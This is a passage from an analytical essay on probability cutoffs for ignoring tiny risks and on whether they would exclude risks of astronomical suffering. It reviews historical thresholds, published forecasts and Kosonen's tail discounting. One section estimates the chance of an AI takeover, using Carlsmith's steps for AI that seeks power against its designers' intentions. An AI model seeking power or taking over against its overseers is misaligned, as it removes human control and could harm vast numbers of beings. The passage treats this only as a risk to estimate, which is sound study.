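| 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 | James Bernoulli | A court being mistaken | Examples of a fixed standard for judges |
| About 1 in 1,000 | Forum commenter | An altruistic effort succeeding | Such events happen less than once in human history |
| 1 in 1,000 | Sebo and Long | A being having feelings | Enough for some moral consideration; not a level for ignoring |
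| 1 in 10,000 | Buffon | An event within a day | Healthy men of 56 do not fear dying today |
| 1 in 100,000 | Daniel Bernoulli | An event within a day | Buffon's test, without the sick |
| 1 in 144,768 | Condorcet | A difference in weekly risk | Men of 47 worry no more than men of 37 |
| 1 in 1 million | US Food and Drug Administration | Cancer over a lifetime | A stricter level brought too little benefit |
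| 1 in 1 million | Borel, for one person | An everyday accident | City dwellers accept it |
| About 1 in 1 billion | Tarsney | A long shot paying off | Uncertainty about the rest of the world |
| 1 in 1.9 billion, in his example | Sotala | One deal paying off | Not expected even once in a lifetime |
| 1 in 10 billion | Forum commenter | Any claim | Nobody can be surer of their own senses |
| 1 in 10^15 | Borel, for the Earth | An event anywhere on Earth | Many more chances to happen |
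| About 1 in 2 × 10^15 | Monton | Any outcome | Personal judgment |
| 1 in 10^50 | Borel, for the cosmos | An event anywhere | Many more chances still |

### A cutoff needs a unit of time

Buffon's figure is a chance per day, so someone who applies it each day can ignore a disaster that is very likely to happen to them over a lifetime. Suppose the risk of a disaster stays at 1 in 10,000 every day. The risk over a year is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^365, or about 3.6 per cent. Over 80 years, or 29,200 days, it is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^29,200, or about 95 per cent.

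Buffon's own illustration runs into this. He describes a man who buys a ticket every day in a daily lottery with one prize and 10,000 blanks. To cure the man of his hopes, Buffon says, one could bet him at even odds that he will be dead before he wins. For a man of 56 those odds are about right, if his risk of death stays at its present level. But if he has an even chance of dying first, he also has an even chance of winning first. Buffon calls his hope zero when, over the rest of his life, it is close to one in two. (It is somewhat lower in fact, because the risk of death rises with age.)

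The regulators' cutoff of one in a million is for a whole lifetime. Spread evenly over 80 years, it comes to one in 29 billion per day. Buffon's cutoff is for a single day, so it is nearly three million times larger than theirs, although the stated figures differ only by a factor of 100.

Lewis's examples use different units as well: a flight, an election and a century. By his rough estimate, crossing a road once without looking carries a risk of injury of about eight in a million. A person who crosses one road a day and never looks would run a risk of about one in five over 80 years. So someone could endorse the habit of looking but use a cutoff to dismiss the risk at each crossing. Lewis responds by loosening his own threshold, so that a risk doesn't count as Pascalian if its probability reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it up.

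Whether a cutoff excludes s-risks can depend on the period over which the probability is measured. If someone thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that an s-risk begins in the next hundred years, then, spread evenly, that is about one in 100,000 per year and one in 37 million per day. A cutoff of one in a million would exclude the risk measured by the day but not by the year, even though the person's belief is the same. There is no obvious reason to measure by the day, since nobody decides afresh each day whether to care about the far future. The period over which a decision has its effects seems a better choice, and for work on s-risks that period is very long.

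### Is every number arbitrary?

Someone who proposes a cutoff has to explain why it should not be ten times higher or lower. *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*, an old treatise on insurance mathematics, notes that Buffon and Condorcet got very different results, calls the fraction arbitrary and does not pursue the matter. The choice hardly matters in the St. Petersburg game, which started the debate, because the cutoffs of Buffon, Daniel Bernoulli and Monton all give believable prices. With Buffon's cutoff of 1 in 10,000, only the first 13 possible results count, so the game is worth about $13. It is worth $16 with Bernoulli's cutoff and only $50 with Monton's, which is 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's.

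When the stakes are very large, the exact cutoff matters a great deal. A commenter on Sotala's post imagines a person who lives 80 years and a near-infinitely bad event. If the event happens every 80.01 years, the cutoff tells the person to ignore it, but if it happens every 79.99 years, preventing it should take over their life. Another commenter proposes phasing the weight in gradually, but then realizes that this would only move the sudden change to a rarer event.

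One reply, found in James Bernoulli's proposal, is that an arbitrary cutoff can still be useful. Nothing special happens at a particular speed limit, but drivers need to know what it is. If a regulator sets a cutoff in advance, officials can't adjust it to suit the case in front of them. This is a good defence of the one-in-a-million cutoff in food safety. It doesn't help someone deciding what to believe about s-risks or whether to work on them, because no authority has set a standard for that and the person wants to know which standard is right.

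Monton replies that the number is partly up to the individual. The treatise on annuities also suggests that it may be useful for each man to work out which risks his own temperament lets him disregard. That is plausible for a gambler, who bears the losses, but harder to accept when the losses fall on others. On this view, two people could agree that a disaster has a one-in-a-billion probability and agree about how many would suffer, yet one could rightly devote a career to preventing it while the other rightly ignored it. Monton's qualifier "within reason" also needs limits, and deciding where to put them is much like the original problem of choosing a cutoff.

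Nick Smith argues that no single cutoff applies to every decision. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his argument, decision theory already requires people to ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, and no rule can demand infinite precision. So in any given decision, people may treat probabilities within some small margin of zero as zero. Because the margin varies with the decision, Smith doesn't have to say that someone should ignore half a million separate one-in-a-million dangers. But his argument shows only that people *may* ignore probabilities within the margin, so his principle permits someone to pay the mugger, or to give up everything to prevent an extremely unlikely s-risk. His argument also doesn't determine the size of the margin in any particular decision.

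Sotala hopes to derive the cutoff instead of choosing it, starting from the long-run argument for expected value. This approach has some merit, because that argument depends on which gambles come up, as Kosonen (2022) points out in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. She describes a Satan who offers humanity 20 million gambles in turn. Each loss brings fifty years of agony, and the chance of ever winning is minute. Expected value favours accepting every time, yet refusing is overwhelmingly likely to turn out better. One commenter on Sotala's post goes further and claims that a specific cutoff exists, the one that gives a person the best median outcome (the middle outcome when all are ranked from worst to best). Calculating it, though, would require knowing all the possible outcomes and their probabilities.

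Sotala's rule also leaves two choices open. The first is how many expected occurrences are too few, and he says he is stuck on this. The second is whose chances to count. He asks whether to use the lifetime of one person or of the whole species, and a commenter suggests the usable lifespan of the universe. The cutoff for one person might be one in a few billion, while the cutoff for all future people would be far smaller. Since s-risks concern the whole future, counting all future people seems more appropriate, and it weakens the case for ignoring s-risks.

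Some writers avoid the problem by basing the cutoff on the quality of the evidence instead of a number. Others accept that the boundary is vague. Kosonen finds it implausible that rationality requires one specific threshold, and Lewis is sure that one in a hundred is not a Pascalian probability without knowing where such probabilities begin. Similarly, people can recognise a bald man without an exact number of hairs. A vague boundary is no trouble in clear cases, such as Pascal's credence in the mugger, which is below every figure in the table except Borel's for the cosmos. But it leaves a very wide disputed range, which includes a probability of one in 100 million that Buffon would ignore and Monton would not.

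## How likely people have judged astronomical suffering to be

A cutoff excludes s-risks only if their probability falls below it, and hardly anyone has published a number for that probability. Writers on the subject mostly use phrases such as "very low" or "not negligible". The few published numbers are answers to several different questions, and most are guesses.

### Numbers for a future in space

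Brian Tomasik, an essayist whose main moral concern is extreme suffering, has been the most willing to give estimates. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, last updated 2019), he gives a probability of about 70 per cent that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevents. His list of credences, *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, puts it at 72 per cent, though he warns that most of the numbers on the list are quick, intuitive guesses.

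Tomasik thinks a civilisation in space would have more ways to multiply suffering than to relieve it. Settlers might take wild animals to other planets. A civilisation that used the energy of many stars might simulate vast numbers of creatures for science, or rely on computer programs that feel something like pain. It might also send missions to help animals suffering on other worlds, but nobody has found animals there, and any that exist may not be able to suffer. Tomasik expects colonisation to increase suffering even if every reachable planet has suffering animals, because life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilisation that used the rest could run far more minds than it could rescue. Total suffering would then rise unless it was extremely rare among those minds.

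This is fairly persuasive if computer minds can suffer, but it leaves out happiness. A future with a million happy beings for every miserable one could still fit Tomasik's description. It would also be an s-risk, since people generally count mixed outcomes as s-risks if they contain vast severe suffering (Knutsson 2025, *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*). But few people would think this million-to-one future worse than extinction.

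Estimates vary greatly depending on whether they take happiness into account. *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks* (Dickens, 2020) compares Tomasik's 72 per cent with answers to the same question from Dickens (40 per cent) and Pablo Stafforini (1 per cent), who ranked 16th on the forecasting site Metaculus at the time. The question originally asked whether colonisation would "cause net suffering". Dickens and Stafforini took that to mean more suffering than happiness, whereas Tomasik's figure leaves happiness out. Stafforini gave 99 per cent to the claim that the amount of suffering would increase, which is higher than Tomasik's figure. Tomasik would give slightly less than 50 per cent to suffering outweighing happiness, as judged by a classical utilitarian (someone who gives equal weight to both). Stafforini has since said that he puts very little weight on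 his answers and no longer endorses either the 1 or the 99 per cent.

All these figures assume that colonisation happens. The same three people also estimated the chance that intelligent life from Earth will colonise the entire galaxy. Tomasik said 50 per cent, Dickens 20 and Stafforini 10. If their views on colonisation in general also hold for the whole galaxy, multiplying the two numbers gives the probability of a colonised galaxy in which suffering outweighs happiness:

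- Tomasik: just under 0.5 × 0.5 = just under 0.25
- Dickens: 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08
- Stafforini: 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

Multiplying Stafforini's two numbers gives one in a thousand. This is the closest thing to a published s-risk probability of that size, but he never multiplied them himself and has disowned one of them. No named writer seems to have proposed one in a thousand as an estimate for an s-risk. The figure is a convenient illustration, and the claim that an s-risk is ten trillion times more likely than the mugger's story is no better supported.

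By 2020, Dickens no longer entirely agreed with his earlier answers, and he put the chance that civilisation lasts a long time but is "net negative or only weakly net positive" at one in three. That range includes both terrible and mildly pleasant futures, so it is unclear how much of the third belongs to s-risks. He then polled a Facebook group on the chance that humanity survives and avoids dystopia but never achieves its potential. The twelve replies averaged 39 per cent. On each of the poll's three questions, answers ranged from 0.1 per cent or less to 90 per cent or more. With so few replies and such a spread, the average means little, and the question left out the dystopias that matter most for s-risks.

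### Judgements in words

Other writers compare s-risks with human extinction. Daniel argued in 2017 that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, and some of his colleagues at the Foundational Research Institute thought extreme suffering might be more likely than extinction. According to 80,000 Hours and the guide from the Center on Long-Term Risk, extinction is much more likely.

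Someone could accept all three judgements, because they cover different ranges of outcomes. Daniel was talking about any future with vastly more suffering than Earth has seen, 80,000 Hours about outcomes worse than extinction, and the guide about only the worst cases. 80,000 Hours also says it is hard to know how likely s-risks are because so few people have studied them.

Some advocates say only that the probability of astronomical suffering is too high to ignore. Baumann wrote in his 2017 FAQ that it "may not be negligible", and the Center for Reducing Suffering thinks it is unreasonable to treat the probability as low enough to neglect. Althaus and Gloor claim in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) that people often underestimate such scenarios. These claims don't help much in judging whether a cutoff would exclude the risk, because "not negligible"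 has no fixed meaning until someone chooses a cutoff.

| Who | What they judged | Judgement | How they reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik, 2011, updated 2019 | Colonising space causes more suffering than it prevents | About 70%, if colonisation happens | Guess backed by arguments |
| Stafforini | Colonising space brings more suffering than happiness | 1%, if it happens; since disowned | Guess |
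| Dickens, about 2017 | The same | 40%, if it happens | Guess |
| Dickens, 2020 | A lasting civilisation that is bad on balance or barely good | 1 in 3 | Guess |
| Dickens's poll, 2020 | Survival without dystopia, short of humanity's potential | 39% on average | Twelve replies |
| Daniel, 2017 | Vastly more suffering than Earth has seen | Not much less likely than extinction caused by AI | Argument |
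| 80,000 Hours | Outcomes worse than extinction | Very low, much lower than extinction | Guess |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | The worst s-risks | Much less likely than extinction | Comparison without a figure |
| Baumann, 2017 | Suffering vastly beyond Earth's past | May not be negligible | Judged plausible |
| Center for Reducing Suffering | The same | Too high to neglect | Many routes and familiar causes |

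### What the comparison with extinction implies

Forecasts of extinction can put rough numbers on these phrases. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a large tournament in which experts and "superforecasters" estimated such risks. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. Hadshar reports, in an account written with the institute, that the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 per cent. Extinction included any fall in the population below 5,000. These forecasts are four years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since, so the same people might answer differently now.

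If Daniel's "not much less likely" means a tenth as likely, s-risks would have a probability of about one in 2,600 on the superforecasters' figure and one in 330 on the experts'. The 80,000 Hours judgement leads to lower numbers when applied to the superforecasters' 1 per cent chance of extinction from any cause by 2100. If outcomes worse than extinction are a hundred times less likely than that, their probability is one in 10,000, and if they are a thousand times less likely, one in 100,000. They would have to be ten thousand times less likely to reach one in a million. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2120 at about one in six, and a hundredth of that is about one in 600.

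All this depends on what 80,000 Hours means by "much", which it doesn't define. The dates also differ, since an s-risk that requires settling other planets might take centuries, while the tournament's main forecasts stop at 2100. In a later survey, the superforecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 1 per cent if artificial general intelligence (AI that can fully replace human labour) arrives by 2070. For extinction by 2200, they put it at 3 per cent. A comparison limited to this century would therefore probably understate the chance of an s-risk.

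Human extinction also doesn't rule out an s-risk. 80,000 Hours points out that an AI system that had wiped out humanity might continue to develop technology, and that animals or digital minds might then suffer on a huge scale. So adding the probabilities of extinction and s-risks as if only one could happen would be a mistake.

### Building an estimate from steps

A more explicit method is to break a scenario into steps and estimate each one on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this for AI that seeks power against its designers' intentions. Hadshar lists his figures for the period up to 2070:

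- It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that can plan: 65 per cent.
- There are strong incentives to build and use them: 80 per cent.
- It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use: 40 per cent.
- Some of these systems do seek power, and cause damage on the scale of a trillion dollars: 65 per cent.

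The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.135, or about 14 per cent. Carlsmith's figure for an existential catastrophe is 5 per cent, so he must give the remaining steps a combined probability of a little over a third.

An estimate of an s-risk can start from there. Suppose that the chance of a takeover by AI is 5 per cent. For the combined probability of a takeover and astronomical suffering to fall below one in a million, the chance of such suffering after a takeover must be less than

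0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002,

which is one in 50,000. Someone who wants to dismiss this route as a less than one-in-a-million risk has to think that at most one takeover in 50,000 would lead there.

The number depends on how likely a takeover is. If a takeover is only as likely as the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent for extinction, the risk falls below the cutoff if fewer than about one takeover in 3,800 would produce astronomical suffering. Among the forecasts Hadshar lists that run to 2100 or later, the lowest for extinction by AI is Fodor's, 0.0005 per cent by 2120, or one in 200,000. With that figure, the risk falls below the cutoff if fewer than one takeover in five would produce astronomical suffering, which is easy to believe. The calculation therefore has very little force against people who don't already think an AI catastrophe fairly likely.

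It is harder to be confident that the probability is as low as one in 50,000. The best reasons for a low figure are that an AI system with strange goals would probably have no interest in making anyone suffer and that computer minds may be unable to suffer. But a 10 per cent chance that computer minds can suffer lowers the figure only by a factor of ten, so the other conditions would still have to make astronomical suffering rarer than one in 5,000. Tomasik argues that a generally intelligent AI system that cared only about making paperclips, a standard example of a pointless goal, would still want to do science, perhaps with experiments on sentient creatures. It would also need many intelligent machines, which he says might themselves be sentient. He allows that some systems of this kind would cause less suffering than one with humane values, but even a large chance of that would leave far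 more than one case in 50,000 where they did not.

The probability of the full chain depends heavily on the estimate for each step. For illustration, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of an AI takeover, a 50 per cent chance that the AI system then expands far enough to run astronomical numbers of minds, a 20 per cent chance that those minds can suffer, and a 10 per cent chance that many of them suffer severely. The probability of all four is 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. A more sceptical person who makes each of the last three numbers ten times smaller gets one in two million. Neither set of numbers is absurd, and the results differ by a factor of a thousand.

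The result also depends on how the steps are chosen. Someone who divides the story into more and more steps and hesitates to call any of them nearly certain will end up with a tiny product, however likely the outcome really is. The chain covers only one way the suffering could come about, and there might be many others.

### Adding up the routes

The Center for Reducing Suffering bases its case on the idea that astronomical suffering could come about in several ways. It argues that even if digital minds proved impossible, animal farming on a cosmic scale and permanent tyranny would still be reasons to worry.

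Suppose ten routes each have a probability of one in 10,000. If no two of them could happen together, the chance that at least one happens is one in 1,000. If they are independent, it is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10, or just under one in 1,000. If all ten depend on the same condition, so that either all of them happen or none does, it is still one in 10,000. Considering all ten routes can therefore raise the probability by a factor of ten at most.

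The routes share some conditions. Knutsson singles out the ability to create vast numbers of new beings, without which even a horrible future would contain a limited number of victims. Most proposed s-risks also require humans or their machines to spread far beyond Earth. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Dickens quotes, would bet against that, since other planets are distant and hostile and he sees no economic reason to live on them. Someone who agrees with him should lower the probability of nearly all the routes at once. But this would make s-risks extremely improbable only if spreading far beyond Earth were itself extremely improbable. Even Stafforini, the most sceptical of the three, put the chance of colonising the whole galaxy at 10 per cent.

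Having many possible routes to astronomical suffering helps little if each is as improbable as the mugger's story. A thousand routes with a probability of one in 10^16 each would have a combined probability of at most one in 10^13. The argument works only if at least one route is fairly plausible on its own, and the historical record of cruelty and neglect matters more for showing this than the number of routes.

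The Center for Reducing Suffering also includes routes to astronomical suffering that nobody has thought of because they depend on technologies that don't exist yet. Tomasik thinks it's plausible that most future suffering will come from something totally unexpected. It is therefore reasonable to raise an estimate based only on known routes, but there may also be unknown safeguards, and nobody knows how much to allow for either.

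### Reasons for low estimates

The main reason to give astronomical suffering a low probability is that very few agents want suffering for its own sake, and nearly all want to avoid it themselves. If people are free to pursue happiness, the future should contain a good deal of it. This is strong evidence against futures in which most beings with any power are miserable.

It applies less to beings without power. Dickens argues that human lives have improved largely because people gain from trading with one another, and that animals and other beings with nothing to trade have gained nothing from this. He cites a 2015 Gallup poll in which 32 per cent of respondents thought animals should have the same rights as people, when about 5 per cent were vegetarian. He admits that such survey answers are unreliable, but the gap is large, and it suggests that people can sincerely disapprove of suffering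 and still pay for it when that is convenient.

*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* argues that most of the expected badness of the future plausibly comes from futures run by indifferent or malicious agents. Malice is rare, but that lowers the probability of only some s-risks. Any estimate for the rest depends on how much indifference would remain in a rich and technically advanced society. Dickens lists several grounds for hope. Advanced AI might work out what people would value on reflection, a small number of altruists might do whatever is necessary, or biological animals might disappear. Each would need fairly specific conditions, and he finds arguments on both sides plausible but none convincing.

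On the other hand, bad futures may be easier to reach than perfect ones. 80,000 Hours notes that a flourishing future may need many things at once, such as justice and beauty as well as happiness, whereas intense suffering is bad almost regardless of what else is present. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly suggests that massive suffering may need fewer conditions than a utopia. But these arguments don't show that bad futures are easier to reach than mediocre ones, which are the main alternative.

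Another reason for a low estimate is that there is no direct evidence of any s-risk in progress. Nobody has built a computer mind that clearly suffers, and no one lives permanently on another planet. This is a good reason not to be confident that an s-risk will occur, but we can't use it to tell a probability of one in a hundred from one in a million, because an event that requires future technology would leave no trace today in either case.

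### Whether such numbers can be trusted

AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* criticizes estimates of this kind in general. It focuses on the probability that AI causes extinction, but its criticism applies at least as well to s-risks, which researchers have studied much less.

Insurers estimate the risk of a car accident from a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20 per cent. Astronomers can work out how often a huge asteroid impact should occur by combining observations of thousands of small impacts with physics. No past events resemble extinction caused by AI closely enough to form a reference class, and there is no reliable theory to replace one, so forecasters have to rely on judgement. Their estimates vary enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the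 upper range of the AI experts' forecasts was at least a hundred times higher than the lower range of the superforecasters'.

The gap can be even wider. The median superforecaster in that tournament put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2030 at one in a million. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* reports that people who work on AI safety, when asked for the chance of human extinction within a decade, gave answers like 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and sometimes 99. The questions differ slightly, but that can't explain a 100,000-fold difference.

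AI as Normal Technology explains why forecasters' track records can't settle such disagreements. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one reports it exactly and the other never goes below 1 per cent. Their scores would hardly differ, because the events they disagree about almost never happen. On one standard scoring method it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the first forecaster comes out ahead, and on another about a trillion. Since most proposed cutoffs are well below 1 per cent, a good track record is no evidence that a forecaster can tell which side of them an s-risk is on.

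There are reasons to expect inflated figures. People who think AI might end the world are more likely to go into AI safety and to spend their time with others who agree. The same is surely true of s-risks, where most estimates come from people who have made suffering a central concern. Michael Aird, who compiled the *Database of existential risk estimates* in 2020, lists this bias among his doubts and notes that many estimates are quick guesses about vaguely worded questions. He adds that the estimates are unlikely to be very independent, because many estimators had probably seen one another's numbers. One much-cited set came from an informal 2008 survey that apparently had only 13 participants, and Aird thinks it influenced his own choice of career.

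Other biases lower the figures. People tend to think that things they want are likely to happen, and few people want to dwell on vast suffering. Nobody knows how large these biases are, so correcting for them replaces one guess with another. Aird still thinks that such estimates are better than words like "plausible", possibly by a wide margin. One advantage is that even a wrong number can be compared with a cutoff.

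None of this shows that the true probability is low. AI as Normal Technology quotes Nick Bostrom's advice that people should include the chance that their assessment is mistaken, which often accounts for most of the overall probability when a risk is improbable but severe. Suppose someone is 99 per cent sure of an argument that makes the probability of an s-risk one in a billion, and thinks the probability is one in ten if the argument is wrong. Their overall credence is about 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. To get below one in a million, they would have to be more than 99.999 per cent sure of the argument, and few arguments about the far future deserve that much trust.

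A critic can reply that this method would make almost anything probable. AI as Normal Technology opens with the example of two people who announce an 80 per cent chance that aliens will land within ten years. By the same arithmetic, anyone who gives their claim a 1 per cent chance of being right should put the chance of a landing at about 0.8 per cent. But they have offered no evidence, so their claim deserves much less than 1 per cent. The calculation about s-risks therefore depends on the reasons for taking the pessimistic alternative seriously, which include factory farming, wars and the possibility of digital minds. These seem to justify a probability above one in 100,000, but nobody can derive an exact figure from them either.

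## Which cutoffs would exclude these risks

Nobody can say exactly how likely an s-risk is, so the table below compares three credences with the proposed cutoffs. One in 1,000 is the usual illustrative figure. One in 100,000 is about the lowest that seems consistent with the record of cruelty and neglect. One in 10 million is the credence of a firm sceptic, and is lower than the one in two million reached by multiplying a chain of sceptical guesses.

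Each entry is the credence divided by the cutoff. A person who uses that cutoff weighs the risk in the ordinary way if the entry is above 1 and ignores it if the entry is below 1.

| Cutoff | Credence of 1 in 1,000 | Credence of 1 in 100,000 | Credence of 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (James Bernoulli) | 0.1: ignore | 0.001: ignore | 0.00001: ignore |
| 1 in 1,000 (James Bernoulli; forum commenter) | 1: borderline | 0.01: ignore | 0.0001: ignore |
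| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | 10: count | 0.1: ignore | 0.001: ignore |
| 1 in 100,000 (Daniel Bernoulli) | 100: count | 1: borderline | 0.01: ignore |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | 145: count | 1.4: count | 0.014: ignore |
| 1 in 1 million (US regulators; Borel, for one person) | 1,000: count | 10: count | 0.1: ignore |
| 1 in 1 billion (Tarsney) | 1 million: count | 10,000: count | 100: count |
| 1 in 1.9 billion (Sotala's example) | 1.9 million: count | 19,000: count | 190: count |
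| 1 in 10 billion (forum commenter) | 10 million: count | 100,000: count | 1,000: count |
| 1 in 10^15 (Borel, for the Earth) | 10^12: count | 10^10: count | 10^8: count |
| 1 in 2 × 10^15 (Monton) | 2 × 10^12: count | 2 × 10^10: count | 2 × 10^8: count |
| 1 in 10^50 (Borel, for the cosmos) | 10^47: count | 10^45: count | 10^43: count |

A credence of one in 1,000 would have to fall below a tenth of its size before Buffon's cutoff excluded the risk, below a thousandth for the regulators', a millionth for Tarsney's and half a trillionth for Monton's. Only James Bernoulli's cutoff of one in 100, an example of a standard for courts, excludes the risk at one in 1,000. On Kosonen's main definition, a person ignores only probabilities below the cutoff, so the borderline cases still count. She also allows for a version that ignores probabilities exactly equal to the cutoff.

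At a credence of one in 100,000, Buffon's cutoff would exclude the risk, and Condorcet's would narrowly include it. At one in 10 million, half of the cutoffs would exclude it.

The table has no cutoff between one in a million and one in a billion, so the same cutoffs exclude the risk for everyone whose credence lies in that range. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* uses one in 100 million, but only as an example in setting out an objection. People in that range therefore differ only over whether they favour a cutoff drawn from everyday risks, such as Buffon's or the regulators', or one of the far smaller ones. The two illustrative chains of guesses about an AI takeover gave one in 2,000, which is above Buffon's cutoff and all the smaller ones, and one in two million, which is below the regulators' cutoff but 500 times Tarsney's.

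These comparisons apply each cutoff as stated, although Buffon's is for a single day and Tarsney and Sotala were writing about the chance that a gamble pays off. The comparisons also treat "an s-risk" as one event with one probability, and their results depend heavily on that assumption.

### Naive discounting

The table uses the simplest form of probability discounting, which Kosonen calls naive discounting. A person using it ignores every outcome whose probability is below the cutoff, divides each remaining probability by their total so that they add up to 1 again, and then calculates expected value.

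Suppose the future has a 90 per cent chance of being good, a 9.99999 per cent chance of being mediocre and a one in 10 million chance of being terrible. A cutoff of one in a million excludes the terrible future. Rescaling the other two probabilities so that they add up to 100 per cent gives 90.000009 and 9.999991 per cent. They hardly change, but the terrible future no longer affects the decision, however bad it is. Rethink Priorities describes this as replacing the real bet with a substitute. The person still believes the terrible future could happen, but ignores it when deciding.

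Which risks a cutoff excludes depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, imagines a game that pays a whole number of dollars, chosen at random between −1 and some very large number. If the largest prize is $2 million, the game pays about $1 million on average and the most a player can lose is $1, so anyone should want to play. But there are 2,000,002 possible results, each with a probability just under one in two million. Someone with a cutoff of one in a million must ignore all of them, which leaves nothing to evaluate.

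Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, make the same complaint using the offer of one extra year of happy life. Someone can describe the offer as a single certain payoff, or as a trillion slightly different payoffs whose probabilities each fall below a cutoff of one in a billion. The choice of description shouldn't matter, because the offer is the same. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, similarly objects that if people ignore improbable states of the world, how they act will depend on how they describe the world.

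An s-risk can fall below a cutoff if its outcomes are divided finely enough. Suppose a person has a credence of one in 1,000 in astronomical suffering and distinguishes 10,000 equally likely numbers of victims. Each number has a probability of one in 10 million, so a cutoff of one in a million excludes them all, even though the person's total credence in astronomical suffering is still one in 1,000. Grouping outcomes together has the opposite effect. The mugger's threat is far too improbable to pass most cutoffs by itself, but it is included in "vast suffering from any cause", which may pass easily.

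Kosonen considers the natural remedy of treating two outcomes as different only if the person prefers one to the other. This prevents pointless divisions, such as separating a cosmic tyranny with grey prisons from an otherwise identical one with white prisons. But anyone who cares about suffering prefers fewer victims to more, and so still has to treat each number of victims as a separate outcome. Kosonen finds the same problem with human extinction. Its value differs very slightly from one day to the next, so every possible date would count as a separate outcome. Each date might then have a negligible probability even if extinction were almost certain, which she calls absurd.

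### Are existential risks too improbable to count?

Kosonen discusses this problem because of what she calls the Low Risks Argument, the argument that existential catastrophes are so unlikely that people should choose as though none will happen. If it justified ignoring the risk of extinction, it would seem even easier to justify ignoring the risk of outcomes worse than extinction, which most writers think are less likely.

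She begins by asking what period the argument covers, since humanity will almost certainly die out eventually. Published estimates are high even for the next hundred years. Toby Ord puts the total existential risk at one in six, which is far above any reasonable cutoff. He gives one in ten for AI that is not aligned with human aims and one in 30 for engineered pandemics. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than a fifty-fifty chance of surviving the century.

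Some single causes do fall below a cutoff. Kosonen puts the chance that an asteroid at least ten kilometres across hits Earth in the next century at one in 150 million, with at least a 1 per cent chance that such a collision would cause human extinction. On those figures, the probability of extinction from this cause is about

1/150,000,000 × 1/100 = 1/15,000,000,000.

That probability is below every cutoff in the table down to one in ten billion, although Monton would still count it. So a person could use a cutoff to dismiss asteroids of this size and still take the danger from AI seriously, which seems sensible. But if someone divides the danger from AI into risks that are each as improbable as such an asteroid, the same cutoff would exclude those risks too.

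Kosonen also cites a conservative estimate that the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at least as bad as human extinction is at least one in 1,000. The same figure is usually used to illustrate s-risks, but extinction could account for nearly all of this estimate, so it is not evidence that astronomical suffering has a probability of one in 1,000.

Her first reply to the Low Risks Argument is that any acceptable way of dividing up outcomes must not lead people to ignore a total risk of one in six, or a one in ten chance of a catastrophe caused by AI. This is convincing, but it rules out bad ways of dividing outcomes without supplying a good one. It is also less useful for s-risks, because most people can see that it is a mistake to ignore a one in six chance of disaster, but it is much less obvious that it is a mistake to ignore a total risk of one in 10 million.

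Kosonen acknowledges that people have questioned the high estimates. Humanity might well recover from a catastrophe that left some survivors, and it is hard to imagine many threats killing everyone in a single sudden disaster. She therefore offers a second reply, based on a better form of discounting, that works even if the probability of extinction is tiny.

### Tail discounting

Beckstead and Thomas propose ignoring outcomes that are unusually extreme in value instead of outcomes that are individually improbable. They call this tail discounting, because the ignored outcomes are at the two ends, or tails, of the range from worst to best. Kosonen's version works as follows:

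1. Rank all the possible outcomes of an option from worst to best.
2. For each outcome, find the probability of getting something at least as bad, and the probability of getting something at least as good.
3. Ignore the outcome if either probability is below the cutoff. Kosonen calls the outcomes that remain "normal".
4. Rescale the probabilities of the normal outcomes so that they add up to 1, and calculate their expected value.
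5. If two options come out equal, choose between them by their full expected value, with nothing ignored.

Describing outcomes more finely no longer makes a difference. Dividing an s-risk into 10,000 possible numbers of victims changes neither the ranking nor the probability of at least any given amount of suffering. In Pruss's game, someone with a cutoff of one in a million would ignore a couple of the smallest payments and a couple of the largest, but still value the game at about $1 million.

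Kosonen refines the calculation by removing exactly as much probability from each end as the cutoff allows. A person with a cutoff of one in a million therefore ignores the worst millionth of the possibilities and the best millionth. She also describes a similar method, stochastic discounting, which replaces the outcomes at each end with the most extreme outcome that remains at that end, instead of leaving them out. This method requires a neutral level that separates good outcomes from bad ones. The two methods give almost the same answers for rare disasters, so "tail discounting" can refer to both here. Replacing the extremes makes the sums simpler.

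### Why extinction escapes the tail

Under tail discounting, an event can count even if its own probability is far below the cutoff. Suppose that someone gives near-term human extinction a probability of one in 10 million, and gives futures worse than extinction one in 1,000. The probability of an outcome at least as bad as extinction is then

0.0000001 + 0.001 = 0.0010001,

which is about a thousand times larger than a cutoff of one in a million. Almost all the remaining probability belongs to futures better than extinction. Extinction is therefore a normal outcome, and the person has to weigh it at its full probability of one in 10 million. Under naive discounting, the same person would ignore it.

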